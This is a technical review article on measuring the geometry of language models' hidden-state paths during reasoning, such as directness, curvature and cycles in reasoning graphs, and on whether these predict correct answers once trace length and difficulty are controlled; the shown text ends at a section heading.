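# Curvature, speed and graph shape of reasoning paths as predictors of correct answers

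## Hidden-state paths and the question of predicting success

A hidden-state path is the sequence of internal activation vectors that a language model produces while it writes out a solution to a problem. Researchers measure how far these paths move, how sharply they turn, and how often they return to a region they had left, then ask whether these measurements differ between solutions that end in a correct answer and solutions that fail. Several groups claim to find such differences. Others reply that much of the difference arises because failed solutions tend to be long and to come from hard questions.

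### From text to a path

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

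Models trained to reason write a good deal before they answer. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, and the number of tokens in it is the trace length. Reasoning models usually put markers around the trace. Ordinary instruction-tuned models don't, so researchers comparing the two have to decide where an instruction-tuned model's trace ends. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) ends it at the first boxed answer in mathematics and at the first block of code in programming.

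A path is the sequence of hidden states at one layer, with one state for each token of the trace. Each state is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. Distances and angles in that space are calculated the same way as in two dimensions. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model from DeepSeek with 7 billion parameters, has 28 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers. A trace of 5,000 tokens gives a path of 5,000 points at one layer, and about 500 million numbers across all the layers. Most studies save only part of this data. Gjølbye and colleagues record five evenly spaced layers and every tenth token, and their archive is still roughly 3 terabytes.

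All of this requires access to the activations, which in practice means using an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Companies that sell access to a closed model return its text and sometimes some token probabilities, but no hidden states. The study by Gjølbye and colleagues took paths from eleven open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. It also recorded which problems Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini solved, but only to help estimate how hard the problems were. The evidence on hidden-state paths thus comes from models smaller than the strongest current systems, and outsiders can't check whether it carries over to those systems.

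### What counts as one point

Studies that all speak of a "trajectory" often build it from quite different points.

The finest unit is the token. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) uses the final-layer state at every token of the trace. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) also treats the trace as a curve with one point per token, at one fixed layer. Neighbouring tokens can have very different states for trivial reasons, such as a comma following a number, so token paths are jumpy.

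*Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) smooths this out by cutting the trace into 500-token segments and averaging the states in each one. The 5,000-token trace then has ten points at each layer, but averaging removes the variation within each segment.

A third choice is to use written steps, which studies handle differently. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, start a new step at every line break and average the states within it. They then sort the averages from all questions into 200 clusters, so each path becomes a walk from cluster to cluster, forming a reasoning graph. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, prompt the model to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. They take one state just before each label and one just before the final answer, without averaging.

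In a conversation, a hidden-state path can have one point per turn. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, study agents that handle airline and retail requests using software tools, as well as mathematics and coding tasks in which the user reveals the problem bit by bit. They record the state at the last token of each user message, before the agent acts. The path for a whole conversation may therefore be short, and each step covers everything the agent wrote and did between two user messages.

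The last unit is the layer. A study can follow one token, or an average over tokens, through the layers instead of following one layer across many tokens. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages the states of all output tokens at each layer and connects the averages in order, starting from the input. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) uses the displacements from each layer to the next. A layer path has the same number of points for every trace a model writes (29 in a model with 28 layers, counting the input), whereas a path over tokens, segments, steps or turns gains points as the text gets longer. Trace length can therefore confound the two kinds of study in different ways.

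The meaning of a measure also depends on the unit. A sharp turn between two tokens is a different event from a sharp turn between two 500-token averages, so finding one more often in failed traces is little evidence about the other. When two studies seem to disagree about whether correct reasoning follows a straighter path, the first thing to check is whether they measured the same kind of path.

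### Why researchers measure the paths

One reason to predict success is to catch failures early. Long traces take a lot of computing time, and an early warning would let an operator stop, restart or intervene. Masoomi and colleagues test predictions that use only the first 20% of the tokens. In Liang and colleagues' work, the agent switches to slower, more deliberate reasoning on turns where the geometry of its path suggests a problem.

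Another use is to choose among answers. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so asking the same question ten times produces ten traces and perhaps four different answers. The common remedy is a majority vote, but this requires ten full traces and fails when most of them share the same mistake. A score computed from the path could help select the better traces or decide when to stop sampling. Vilas and colleagues note that judging the text instead would take human or model annotators, and that the written reasoning may not reflect the strategy the model uses.

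The third motive is scientific. Reasoning-trained models write far more text than the models they derive from, and Gjølbye and colleagues ask whether they only compute for more steps or also follow a different internal path. Answering this requires comparing models on the same problems, for instance QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Such a comparison can answer the question without helping anyone pick the correct trace out of ten, because a feature that differs between two models may not differ between one model's correct and incorrect attempts.

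### AUROC and rank correlation

Most of the studies report one of two statistics. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits outcomes that are either right or wrong. It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one correct and one failed trace, in which the correct trace has the higher score, with ties counted as half. For example, if three correct traces score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two failed ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to the outcome gives an AUROC near 0.5, and one that always ranks correct traces higher gives 1. Values well below 0.5 are also informative, since flipping the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8.

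AUROC needs no threshold and is unaffected by the share of traces that are correct. Its value depends on which pairs of correct and incorrect traces are counted, and much of the dispute over hidden-state paths is about that choice.

Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) suits two quantities that both vary by degree, such as difficulty and trace length. It replaces each value with its rank and measures how well the two orders agree. For example, if five questions, ordered from easiest to hardest, produce traces of 400, 900, 700, 2,500 and 9,000 tokens, the difficulty ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the length ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Two questions differ by one rank each, so the squared differences add up to 2. With n questions and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is that sum, so here ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Perfect agreement gives 1, exact reversal gives −1, and no monotonic relation gives a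 value near 0. If the longest trace had 90,000 tokens instead of 9,000, ρ would be the same, which is useful because a few traces are always extremely long.

### Trace length and question difficulty

Hard questions produce longer traces and more errors, so path shape can predict failure even if it is unrelated to how well an attempt is going.

Trace length affects measures of path geometry partly through arithmetic. Every extra token adds a step to a token path and increases the total distance. The straight-line distance from start to finish grows as fast only if the path never bends, so a longer path almost always looks less direct. Gjølbye and colleagues point out that ecologists who track animals have long known this about straightness measures. Liang and colleagues describe the same problem in conversations, where failed episodes run longer because of retries and stalls, and a longer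 path accumulates more curvature and spread whether or not the agent succeeds. If length fully explained the link between geometry and success, counting tokens would predict success as well as any geometric measure, and anyone can count tokens on a closed model.

Difficulty can affect the prediction through the length of the trace, but also more directly. The model computes every hidden state in the trace from the preceding tokens, including those of the question, so the states can carry information about the type of problem. A classifier trained on them may learn that the model usually fails at competition geometry and usually succeeds at school arithmetic. It would then predict failure fairly well without detecting anything about the particular attempt.

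Controlling for either trace length or question difficulty does not remove the influence of the other. Traces of equal length may answer questions of very different difficulty, and the length of traces on a single question may vary by thousands of tokens.

### Pooled and within-question comparison

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a score that predicts correctness well by tracking only the difficulty of the question. The paper is about confidence measured from a model's token probabilities, but the example applies to any score, including one computed from a path. A model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets the easy one right 9 times and the hard one right once. A score of 1 for every trace on the easy question and 0 for every trace on the hard one matches the outcome of 18 of the 20 traces, although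 it depends only on which question the model was answering.

Pool all twenty traces and there are 10 correct and 10 failed, which makes 100 pairs:

| Correct trace from | Failed trace from | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy question | hard question | 81 | correct trace scores higher | 81 |
| easy question | easy question | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| hard question | hard question | 9 | tie | 4.5 |
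| hard question | easy question | 1 | correct trace scores lower | 0 |

The credit adds up to 90 out of a possible 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.9. Every pair within either question is a tie, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5. Using this score to pick the correct trace among ten attempts at the hard question would work no better than choosing at random.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts the relation in general form. Let λ be the share of correct–failed pairs in which both traces answer the same question. Then

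pooled AUROC = λ × within-question AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-question AUROC.

In the example, λ is 18/100 and the between-question part is 81/82, or about 0.988, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, or 0.9. λ is smaller for larger benchmarks. With fifty easy and fifty hard questions of the same kind, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs share a question, so λ falls below 0.4% and the pooled figure reflects almost nothing about attempts at the same problem. Bulut also points out that if a study collects a single trace per question, λ is zero, and no pooled AUROC, however high, can by itself show that the score picks up anything about the attempt.

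A score that only separates questions can still help an operator decide which ones need more samples or a stronger model. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a prediction target in its own right. But such a score can't support a claim that correct reasoning has a characteristic shape.

Within-question comparison requires several traces per question, and it excludes questions that the model always solves or always fails, because they have no pairs of correct and incorrect traces to compare. Zhou and colleagues weight the remaining questions equally, so a question with 9 pairs counts as much as one with 25. The comparison controls for difficulty but not for trace length. If the failed attempts at a question are longer than the correct ones, any measure that grows with length will separate them, and the within-question AUROC will rise above 0.5 even if the shape of the path contributes nothing.

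## How the measures are computed, and what a random path would score

Even a random path has some directness, some average turning angle and some number of revisits, and most of these values change as the path gains points. Judging an observed value therefore requires comparing it with what a random path with the same number of points would score.

### Step size, path length and directness

Label the recorded points of a path h₀, h₁, …, h_N, so that the path has N steps. If a study keeps every tenth token, N is about a tenth of the trace length. Step t is the vector vₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. Its size, written ‖vₜ‖, is the ordinary distance between the two points: the square root of the sum of the squared differences. When every step covers the same number of tokens, step size is also the speed of the path. Then

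path length = ‖v₁‖ + ‖v₂‖ + … + ‖v_N‖

directness = ‖h_N − h₀‖ / path length

The path (0,0), (3,0), (3,4), (0,4) goes three units right, four up and three left. Its step sizes are 3, 4 and 3, so its path length is 10. Its directness is the distance from start to end divided by the path length, which is 4/10, or 0.4. Directness ranges from 0 for a path that returns to its starting point to 1 for a straight line.

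Directness depends on where the path stops. Without its last step, the example path would end at (3,4), 5 units from the start after 7 units of travel, and its directness would be 0.71. A study's rule for deciding where the reasoning ends can therefore affect its results. Gjølbye and colleagues tried several rules, and their length-corrected correlations between directness and difficulty changed by 0.009 on average for reasoning models, whose traces have explicit end markers, and by 0.09 for instruction-tuned models, whose traces don't.

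### Turning angle and Menger curvature

The turning angle between two consecutive steps is

θₜ = arccos( vₜ · vₜ₊₁ / (‖vₜ‖ ‖vₜ₊₁‖) )

where the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. In the example, (3,0) · (0,4) = 0 and (0,4) · (−3,0) = 0, so both turning angles are 90 degrees.

Menger curvature uses three consecutive points A, B and C. It is the inverse of the radius of the circle through them:

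κ = 4 × area of triangle ABC / (|AB| × |BC| × |AC|)

In a space with thousands of dimensions, the triangle's area is ½√(‖p‖²‖q‖² − (p·q)²), where p = B − A and q = C − A. At the first corner of the example, p = (3,0) and q = (3,4), so the area is ½√(9 × 25 − 81) = 6 and κ = 24/(3 × 4 × 5) = 0.4. The circle has a radius of 2.5. The second corner is a mirror image of the first, so its curvature is also 0.4.

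Gjølbye and colleagues summarise these values by curvature variability, the standard deviation of κ along the path, which measures how unevenly the path bends rather than how much. The example path scores 0 because both corners bend equally. A straight line and a circle would also score 0.

Directness and Menger curvature both equal 0.4 here by coincidence. Directness is a ratio of two distances, so it has no unit, while Menger curvature is one over a distance. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 leaves directness and the turning angles unchanged but reduces Menger curvature to 0.04. Hidden states can differ in overall scale between layers and between models, so differences in raw Menger curvature between them can reflect scale alone. Gjølbye and colleagues avoid this by correlating curvature variability with difficulty separately for each model and layer, because rescaling all of a model's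 states at one layer doesn't change how its problems rank on curvature variability.

Curvature is also zero when a path fully reverses direction, provided the two steps differ in length. The formula is κ = 2 sin θ / |AC|, where θ is the turning angle, and the sine is zero at both 0 and 180 degrees. For a step of 3 units followed by a step of 2, the curvature rises to 0.55 at 90 degrees and peaks at 0.67 near 132 degrees, then falls to 0.32 at 170 degrees and to zero at 180. The points (0,0), (3,0), (1,0) therefore score the same as three points on a straight line going forward. If the two steps are equal, a full reversal makes A and C coincide, and the formula divides zero by zero.

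Exact reversals rarely occur among real hidden states, so the dependence on step size probably matters more in practice. For two equal steps of size s, the formula reduces to κ = 2 sin(θ/2)/s. A right-angle turn therefore has a curvature of 1.41 when the steps are of size 1 and 0.14 when they are of size 10. If the turning angles along a path are similar, curvature variability mostly measures how uneven the step sizes are.

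### Curvature on sentence paths

Work on the curvature of language-model paths predates the work on reasoning traces. *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) adapts the measure from a 2019 vision study by Hénaff and colleagues, replacing video frames with tokens. Curvature in this paper is the turning angle averaged over a sentence. This differs from Menger curvature, which is computed from circles, so two papers that both report curvature may be reporting different quantities.

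GPT2-XL, a model with 48 layers, processed 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words, and each layer's average angle was compared with the first layer's. The angle fell from the early to the middle layers, and in many sentences it rose again towards the end. An untrained copy of the model showed no such change. Across five models of the same family, from 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, larger models straightened the sentences' paths more. More training data also increased the straightening, up to a point. A small model trained on 1 million words barely straightened the paths, while one trained on 100 million words straightened them about as much as one trained on a billion.

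In the same study, GPT2-XL received the first three tokens of 5,815 sentences and wrote the next seven. The model's continuations followed straighter paths than the human-written ones, and the difference was largest around layer 20. In the middle layers, sentences with more predictable words also had lower turning angles. A low turning angle in a reasoning trace may therefore come from predictable wording, regardless of how good the reasoning is.

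The straighter paths are only relatively straight. The axes of Hosseini and Fedorenko's plots of sentence averages run from about 100 to 130 degrees, so even in the straightened layers a typical step points partly backwards. They suggest that straight paths help the model predict its next state by extending a line. They also allow for another explanation, that context changes slowly in language and makes the states change slowly too. They did not test causation, which would require changing only the curvature.

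### Building a reasoning graph

A reasoning graph drops most of this geometry and records which regions the trace passed through. Minegishi and colleagues take the average state of each line, by default at a layer 90% of the way through the model, and group these averages into their 200 clusters with K-means, which starts from 200 provisional centres. It then alternates between assigning every average to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its members, until the assignments stop changing. They then replace each line with its cluster and draw an arrow from each cluster in the sequence to the next.

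All questions share the same clusters, but each graph's arrows come from a single trace. On school arithmetic, one cluster held mostly multiplications, another mostly additions, and a third mostly lines where the model wrote "Wait" and checked itself.

Suppose a trace has five written steps that fall in clusters A, B, C, A and D. Its arrows are A→B, B→C, C→A and A→D. The fourth step is a revisit because the trace left A and came back. The sequence A, A, B has no revisit, because the trace doesn't leave A between the first two steps.

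The cycle count is the largest number of repeat visits to any one node. In the example it is 1, because the trace returns only once, to A. The count does not add up returns to different nodes, so a trace that returns once to each of ten nodes also scores 1.

Each node has a shortest route along the arrows to every other node it can reach, and the diameter is the length of the longest of these routes. In the trace, the only route from B to D is B→C→A→D, which is three arrows long. No other pair of nodes needs a longer route, so the diameter is 3 if every arrow counts as 1.

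The small-world index combines two properties, each relative to a random graph of the same size. One is clustering: ignore the direction of the arrows, take each node with at least two neighbours, and find the share of its pairs of neighbours that are themselves linked. A has three neighbours, of which only B and C are linked, so its share is 1/3. B and C each have a share of 1, and the average is C = 7/9. The other is the average shortest route over all reachable pairs, here L = 15/9. With n nodes and k neighbours per node on average, Minegishi and colleagues approximate the random-graph values as C_rand = k/(n − 1) and L_rand = ln n / ln k, and define

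small-world index = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand)

The example has n = 4 and k = 2, so C_rand = 2/3 and L_rand = 2. The index is (7/6)/(5/6) = 1.4. A high index means the graph has tight local groups joined by short routes. In a large, sparse graph, C_rand is very small, so a few triangles can produce a large index. For example, with 80 nodes and an average of 2.5 neighbours each, C_rand is 0.032, and an average clustering of 0.1 is about three times that.

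The paper's sample code differs from this description, which changes the results. The code gives every arrow a length, and the paper defines the distance between two nodes as the distance between their cluster centres. If the four arrows in the example have lengths 3, 4, 5 and 6, the diameter becomes 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. It would be 150 if the hidden states were ten times as large. The small-world index also changes, because the code divides a route length in activation units by a random-graph value counted in links. With lengths of 3, 4, 5 and 6, the index falls from 1.4 to 0.31, even though the trace visited the same clusters in the same order.

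The code's cycle count also differs from the definition in the text. The code finds the first node that the trace revisits, counts the repeats of that node and stops. For the sequence A, B, A, C, D, C, E, C it returns 1, for the one return to A, while the definition gives 2, for the two returns to C. The code also counts an immediate repeat as a cycle unless an earlier stage has removed it. The authors call the code a sketch, so their experiments may have used a version closer to the text.

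### Paths without structure

Two simple kinds of structureless path give usable baselines. The figures below are arithmetic from the definitions, except where they come with a source.

The first is a random walk, in which every step has the same size s and a fresh random direction. The squared distance from start to finish is the sum of the N squared step sizes plus the dot products between different steps. Those products average zero, because the directions are unrelated. The squared distance is therefore about Ns² and the distance about s√N. The path length is Ns, so

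directness ≈ s√N / Ns = N^(−1/2)

A random walk scores about 0.2 over 25 steps, 0.1 over 100 and 0.02 over 2,500, although only its length has changed. If the step sizes vary, the score is multiplied by the ratio of the root-mean-square step to the mean step.

The square root of the mean squared displacement only approximates the mean displacement. Byers (2001), in *Correlated random walk equations of animal dispersal resolved by simulation*, found that the approximation can be off by up to 12% for an animal moving over flat ground. The error shrinks as the number of dimensions grows and is negligible for a walk that spreads over thousands of them.

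The turning angles of a random walk centre on 90 degrees. In a plane they are spread evenly from 0 to 180 degrees, but in many dimensions two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. With d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has 3,584 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 0.017, or about one degree. If the states vary mainly along ten directions, it is closer to 18 degrees.

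In the other baseline, each point is an independent draw around a fixed centre, as if the model produced every state afresh. In many dimensions, all such points lie about the same distance r from one another. The path length is then about Nr and the distance from the first to the last point is about r, so directness is about 1/N. Any three consecutive points form a nearly equilateral triangle with inside angles of about 60 degrees, so the turning angle is about 180 − 60 = 120 degrees. Scatter around a centre is therefore enough to produce an average turning angle of 120 degrees, without any backtracking by the model.

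Real token paths probably combine a random walk with independent scatter. Suppose the centre takes a random step of size a at each token, and each token's state lies at a distance b from the centre in a random direction. The cosine of the typical turning angle is then −b²/(a² + 2b²). With a = 0 the angle is 120 degrees, and with a = b it is about 109. A drifting centre is therefore enough to produce a drop of ten degrees, which fits the less interesting explanation that Hosseini and Fedorenko allow for. In line with this, *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) reports that direction hardly persists from one word to the next at the layer it calls predictive, and describes each word there as a fresh computation.

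### What ecologists know about straightness

Gjølbye and colleagues cite two ecological works on straightness, a 2004 paper by Simon Benhamou on measuring how tortuous an animal's path is and a later review. The review, *Random walk models in biology* (Codling, Plank and Benhamou, 2008), describes the correlated random walk, in which each step tends to point roughly the same way as the one before. This model is more realistic than a pure random walk because most animals tend to move forwards. The influence of the starting direction still fades, and in the long run the walker is equally likely to be heading in any direction.

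Forward persistence therefore raises directness without stopping its decline. If c is the average cosine of the turning angle, the standard result for a long walk with equal steps is

directness ≈ √((1 + c)/(1 − c)) × N^(−1/2)

With c = 0.5, which corresponds to turns of about 60 degrees, the score is 1.7 times that of a pure random walk. A walk four times as long is still half as direct. Benhamou (2018) extended the relation between displacement and path length from two dimensions to three. The formula above holds in any number of dimensions if the turns have no preferred direction around the line of travel. If the path drifts steadily in one direction, directness levels off above zero as the path gets longer. If the path is pulled towards a fixed region, displacement stays bounded while path length keeps growing, so directness falls towards zero faster than in a random walk.

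The same formula shows that the average turning angle does not determine directness. A correlated walk with c = −0.5 and a path through independent points both turn by 120 degrees on average, but after 100 steps the walk has a directness of about 0.06 and the path through independent points has 0.01. In the second path, each step tends to cancel the previous step's move away from the centre, so deviations never accumulate. A study that reports only one of the two measures therefore omits information.

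A method from a study of worms could be used to build a separate baseline for each path. For every recorded track, *Directional Locomotion of C. elegans in the Absence of External Stimuli* generated 100,000 artificial tracks with the same number of steps, drawing step sizes and turning angles at random from the real one. It then calculated how often an artificial track ended at least as far from its start as the worm did. The method would carry over to hidden states and would control for the number of points, the spread of step sizes and the typical turn at once. However, the comparison can mislead, because a path of independent points would look much less direct than its artificial copies, 0.01 against 0.06 in the example above, even though it has no structure beyond staying near a centre.

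### Random visits to clusters

Graph measures need a different baseline. Suppose each written step falls at random in one of 200 equally likely clusters. After T steps, the trace has visited 200 × (1 − (199/200)^T) different clusters on average, and the remaining steps are revisits. That gives about 0.9 revisits for 20 steps and about 21 for 100 steps. Leaving out immediate repeats lowers these figures to 0.8 and just under 21. Five times as many steps produce more than twenty times as many revisits because later steps are more likely to land on a cluster the trace has already visited.

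These random traces therefore often contain cycles, even though they have no tendency to re-examine earlier work. Nearly six in ten of the 20-step traces revisit at least one cluster, and practically all of the 100-step traces do. The cycle count grows much more slowly than the total number of returns. A random 100-step trace makes about 21 returns, but its most-visited cluster usually has two repeat visits and sometimes three.

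The baseline is also too low for most real traces, because clusters are never equally likely. The 200 clusters cover every question in the benchmark, and a trace on a probability problem is unlikely to enter geometry clusters. If a question involves only 40 clusters, the expected number of returns in 20 steps rises from 0.9 to about 4. A fairer baseline would shuffle the clusters that the trace visited, or draw from those that other traces on the same question visit.

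If a trace never revisits a cluster, its graph is a chain. A chain of T written steps has a diameter of T − 1 arrows, so 20 steps give a diameter of 19. It contains no triangles, so its small-world index is 0. Revisits open shortcuts, which can only shorten routes, so for a fixed number of steps, more revisits tend to go with a smaller diameter. When the number of steps grows, revisits and diameter can rise together, and a model that writes longer traces may score higher on both for that reason alone.

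### Layer, stride, segment size and number of clusters

Researchers also choose how to sample the path, and these choices can shift a score by more than the differences they hope to find. Here are the baselines for one trace of 5,000 tokens under the sampling schemes of the main studies:

| Points of the path | Steps | Random walk: directness, turning angle | Independent points: directness, turning angle |
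|---|---|---|---|
| every token | 4,999 | 0.014, 90° | 0.0002, 120° |
| every tenth token | 499 | 0.045, 90° | 0.002, 120° |
| averages of 500 tokens | 9 | 0.40, 76° | 0.11, 120° |

The bottom row shows a side effect of averaging. A random walk has no persistence, but consecutive steps between segment averages share part of the same drift, so their cosine is about 0.25 and the turning angle falls to 76 degrees. Directness is 0.40 for the averaged path, compared with 0.33 for nine ordinary random steps. A researcher could easily mistake turning angles below 90 degrees between segment averages for purposeful motion.

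Stride, the gap between recorded tokens, changes turning angles unless the path is a pure random walk or pure scatter. In the mixed path with a = b, the angle is 109 degrees when every token is recorded and about 95 when every tenth is, because the drift accumulates over ten tokens while the scatter stays the same. Directness for the 5,000-token trace rises from 0.008 to 0.041. In persistent paths, turning angles start below 90 degrees and rise toward it as stride increases. Bailey and Claridge (2026), in *Effect of sampling on the descriptive distributions of correlated random walks*, analysed the effect of keeping every second point of a two-dimensional walk with equal steps. Each new turning angle combines the old angle at that point with half of each neighbouring angle, with signs that depend on the local shape. Its variance is therefore 1.5 times the old one before angles beyond a half-turn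 wrap around. They note that coarser sampling makes such a walk look increasingly like a pure random walk. Subsampling can also create correlations between successive turning angles that the original walk didn't have.

A stride of ten tokens lands on sentence ends only by chance, yet the path changes around them. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) aligned a language model's hidden states to sentence ends in stories and found that the path straightened briefly at the last word of a sentence and took its largest steps between tokens just after it. A trace with many short sentences contains more of these changes than one with a few long sentences, so its average step size and turning angle may differ for that reason.

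Differences in the length of written steps can also affect the measures. If token states scatter independently, the average of a 4-token line lies about five times as far from the centre as the average of a 100-token line. Short lines such as "So x = 4" then produce large jumps between steps and may land in different clusters from longer lines that serve the same purpose.

The choice of layer affects both shape and scale. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) measured straightening on 600 passages in Google's Gemma-2-27B. Straightening increased from the early layers, peaked at layers 15 to 25 and declined towards the output. It was weaker for random text. Two studies that sample different layers can therefore disagree about turning angles even on the same model and traces. Measures that depend on scale also change if the vectors grow longer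 from layer to layer. Minegishi and colleagues find larger graph diameters at deeper layers and interpret this as broader exploration, but growing vectors would produce the same trend because arrow lengths are distances between cluster centres.

The number of clusters determines how coarse each "region" is. With uniform random visits, 20 steps produce about 3.4 returns among 50 clusters, 1.8 among 100 and 0.9 among 200. Minegishi and colleagues tried all three settings on school arithmetic problems and found cycles in more traces when they used fewer clusters, as expected from random visits. The reasoning model's traces contained cycles more often than the base model's at every setting, so this result does not depend on the choice of 200 clusters. But cycle counts change with the number of clusters, so they are not comparable between studies that use different numbers.

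## Comparisons between models: cycles and diameter in reasoning graphs

Reasoning-trained models return to earlier regions of their hidden-state space more often than their base models do, and their paths spread more widely. Minegishi and colleagues found this by comparing Qwen2.5 base models with distilled versions, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base models on solutions written by R1, its large reasoning model. The two models in each pair share an architecture and a starting point, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the extra training.

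The questions came from three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems from an invitational exam for American high-school students). The graphs used the default 200 clusters and 90% depth.

### More cycles and wider graphs

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged about five cycles per sample, according to a project summary from ABCI, a Japanese supercomputing facility for AI research. Its small-world index was about six times that of Qwen2.5-32B, and its graphs had larger diameters. Minegishi and colleagues interpret the larger diameters as broader exploration.

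The sixfold ratio is less striking than it sounds because traces without revisits score 0 on this index. If the base model solves most problems in a few lines without going back, its average will be close to zero, and almost any model that goes back will score several times higher. Minegishi and colleagues also report that the reasoning models' graphs have more clustering and longer routes. Longer routes lower the index, so the increase must come from the clustering.

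The differences between reasoning and base models grew from GSM8K to MATH500 to AIME 2024. According to ABCI's summary, nearly 100% of traces on AIME 2024 have at least one cycle. The presence of a cycle therefore can't separate correct from failed traces on that benchmark, though the number of cycles still could.

Problem difficulty also complicates the link between cycles and accuracy. More cycles go with higher accuracy across models but with lower accuracy across benchmarks, since AIME problems produce the most cycles and the most errors. Anyone who pooled one model's traces from all three benchmarks would probably find that more cycles predict wrong answers.

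### Model size

Minegishi and colleagues also compared distilled models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally had reasoning graphs with more cycles and larger diameters, and they solved more problems. The reported positive correlation with accuracy is across model averages, so we can't infer from it whether the traces with more cycles were the ones that reached the right answer.

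The comparison also rests on very few points. DeepSeek distilled R1 into four sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), and any property that grows with size will correlate with accuracy across them. A random ordering of four models would match their accuracy ranking one time in 24.

Cycle detection rates don't rank the models exactly by accuracy. The 14-billion model reached 100% but scored below the 32-billion model. If the two smaller models fall in the expected order, the rank correlation is 0.8, and four items in random order would do at least that well one time in six. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the 14-billion model's lower score to language mixing, where a model switches languages partway through its reasoning. That may be right, but they offered it after the fact for the one model that broke the pattern. It also implies that a model can have many cycles for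 reasons that don't improve its accuracy.

The growth in diameter may also come from the scale of the activations, which sets the lengths of the arrows. Hidden states have 1,536 coordinates in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest. If every coordinate varied by the same amount in both models, distances in the larger one would be √(5,120/1,536), or about 1.8, times as long. Training also affects each model's scale, so the actual factor could be larger or smaller. Measuring diameter by counting arrows instead of adding up their lengths would remove this dependence on scale.

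### The s1 datasets

A comparison of training data comes closer to an experiment. The s1 dataset contains 1,000 questions with worked reasoning traces, meant for fine-tuning. Version 1.0 used traces from a Google Gemini model, and version 1.1 replaced them with traces from DeepSeek-R1 for the same questions. Minegishi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on version 1.1 gave larger graph diameters, along with better scores:

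| Fine-tuning data | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Graph diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-v1.0 | 92.6% | 50.0% | smaller |
| s1-v1.1 | 94.4% | 56.7% | larger |

The authors suggest that graph properties could help people evaluate and build datasets of this kind. They add on their conference poster that the s1 prompts yield larger graphs than the prompts from LIMO, another small fine-tuning dataset.

The differences in accuracy are small, at two of 30 problems on AIME 2024 (50.0% versus 56.7%) and nine of 500 on MATH500. If each score comes from one attempt per problem and we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points on AIME and 1.6 on MATH500. Chance could therefore easily produce the observed gaps of 6.7 and 1.8 points. A real difference in this direction is plausible because R1 was a strong teacher, but these results hardly show that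 accuracy rises with graph width.

Even a large gain in accuracy would not show whether diameter contributed to it. A model fine-tuned on R1's traces learns R1's methods, its habit of checking and the length of its solutions at the same time. Any of these could raise accuracy, and longer solutions alone would increase the diameter of the graphs. A more convincing test would be to select one of several datasets by diameter alone and check whether it trains the best model.

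### The number of steps

In an example on the poster by Minegishi and colleagues, the reasoning model writes about nine lines and the base model five. Writing more is enough to give a reasoning model more chances to revisit a cluster. The problem is to find how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The base model miscalculates 120 ÷ 0.4 as 360 minutes and answers 6 hours. The reasoning model makes the same mistake, then writes "Wait", redoes the calculation and gets 5 hours.

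If each line fell at random into one of 40 equally likely clusters, five lines would have about a 14% chance of a revisit, and nine lines would have about a 50% chance. Real traces on hard problems are far longer. With 40 clusters, the most-visited cluster would have five repeat visits after roughly 90 random steps, and with 200 clusters this would take about 300 steps. A 5,000-token trace with 25 tokens per line has 200 steps, and a random trace that long over 40 clusters would have a cycle count of about nine. We therefore can't treat an average cycle count of five as evidence of deliberate returning without knowing how many steps the traces had and how many clusters were used.

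Correcting the cycle count and the diameter by subtracting everything that the number of steps predicts could remove some of the real effect. A model that checks its work writes more steps because it checks, so the length is partly a result of the behaviour that the cycle count is meant to capture. Comparing the traces with shuffled versions of themselves would show whether the returns to earlier points have structure, but not whether they help.

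### Useful checks and empty repetition

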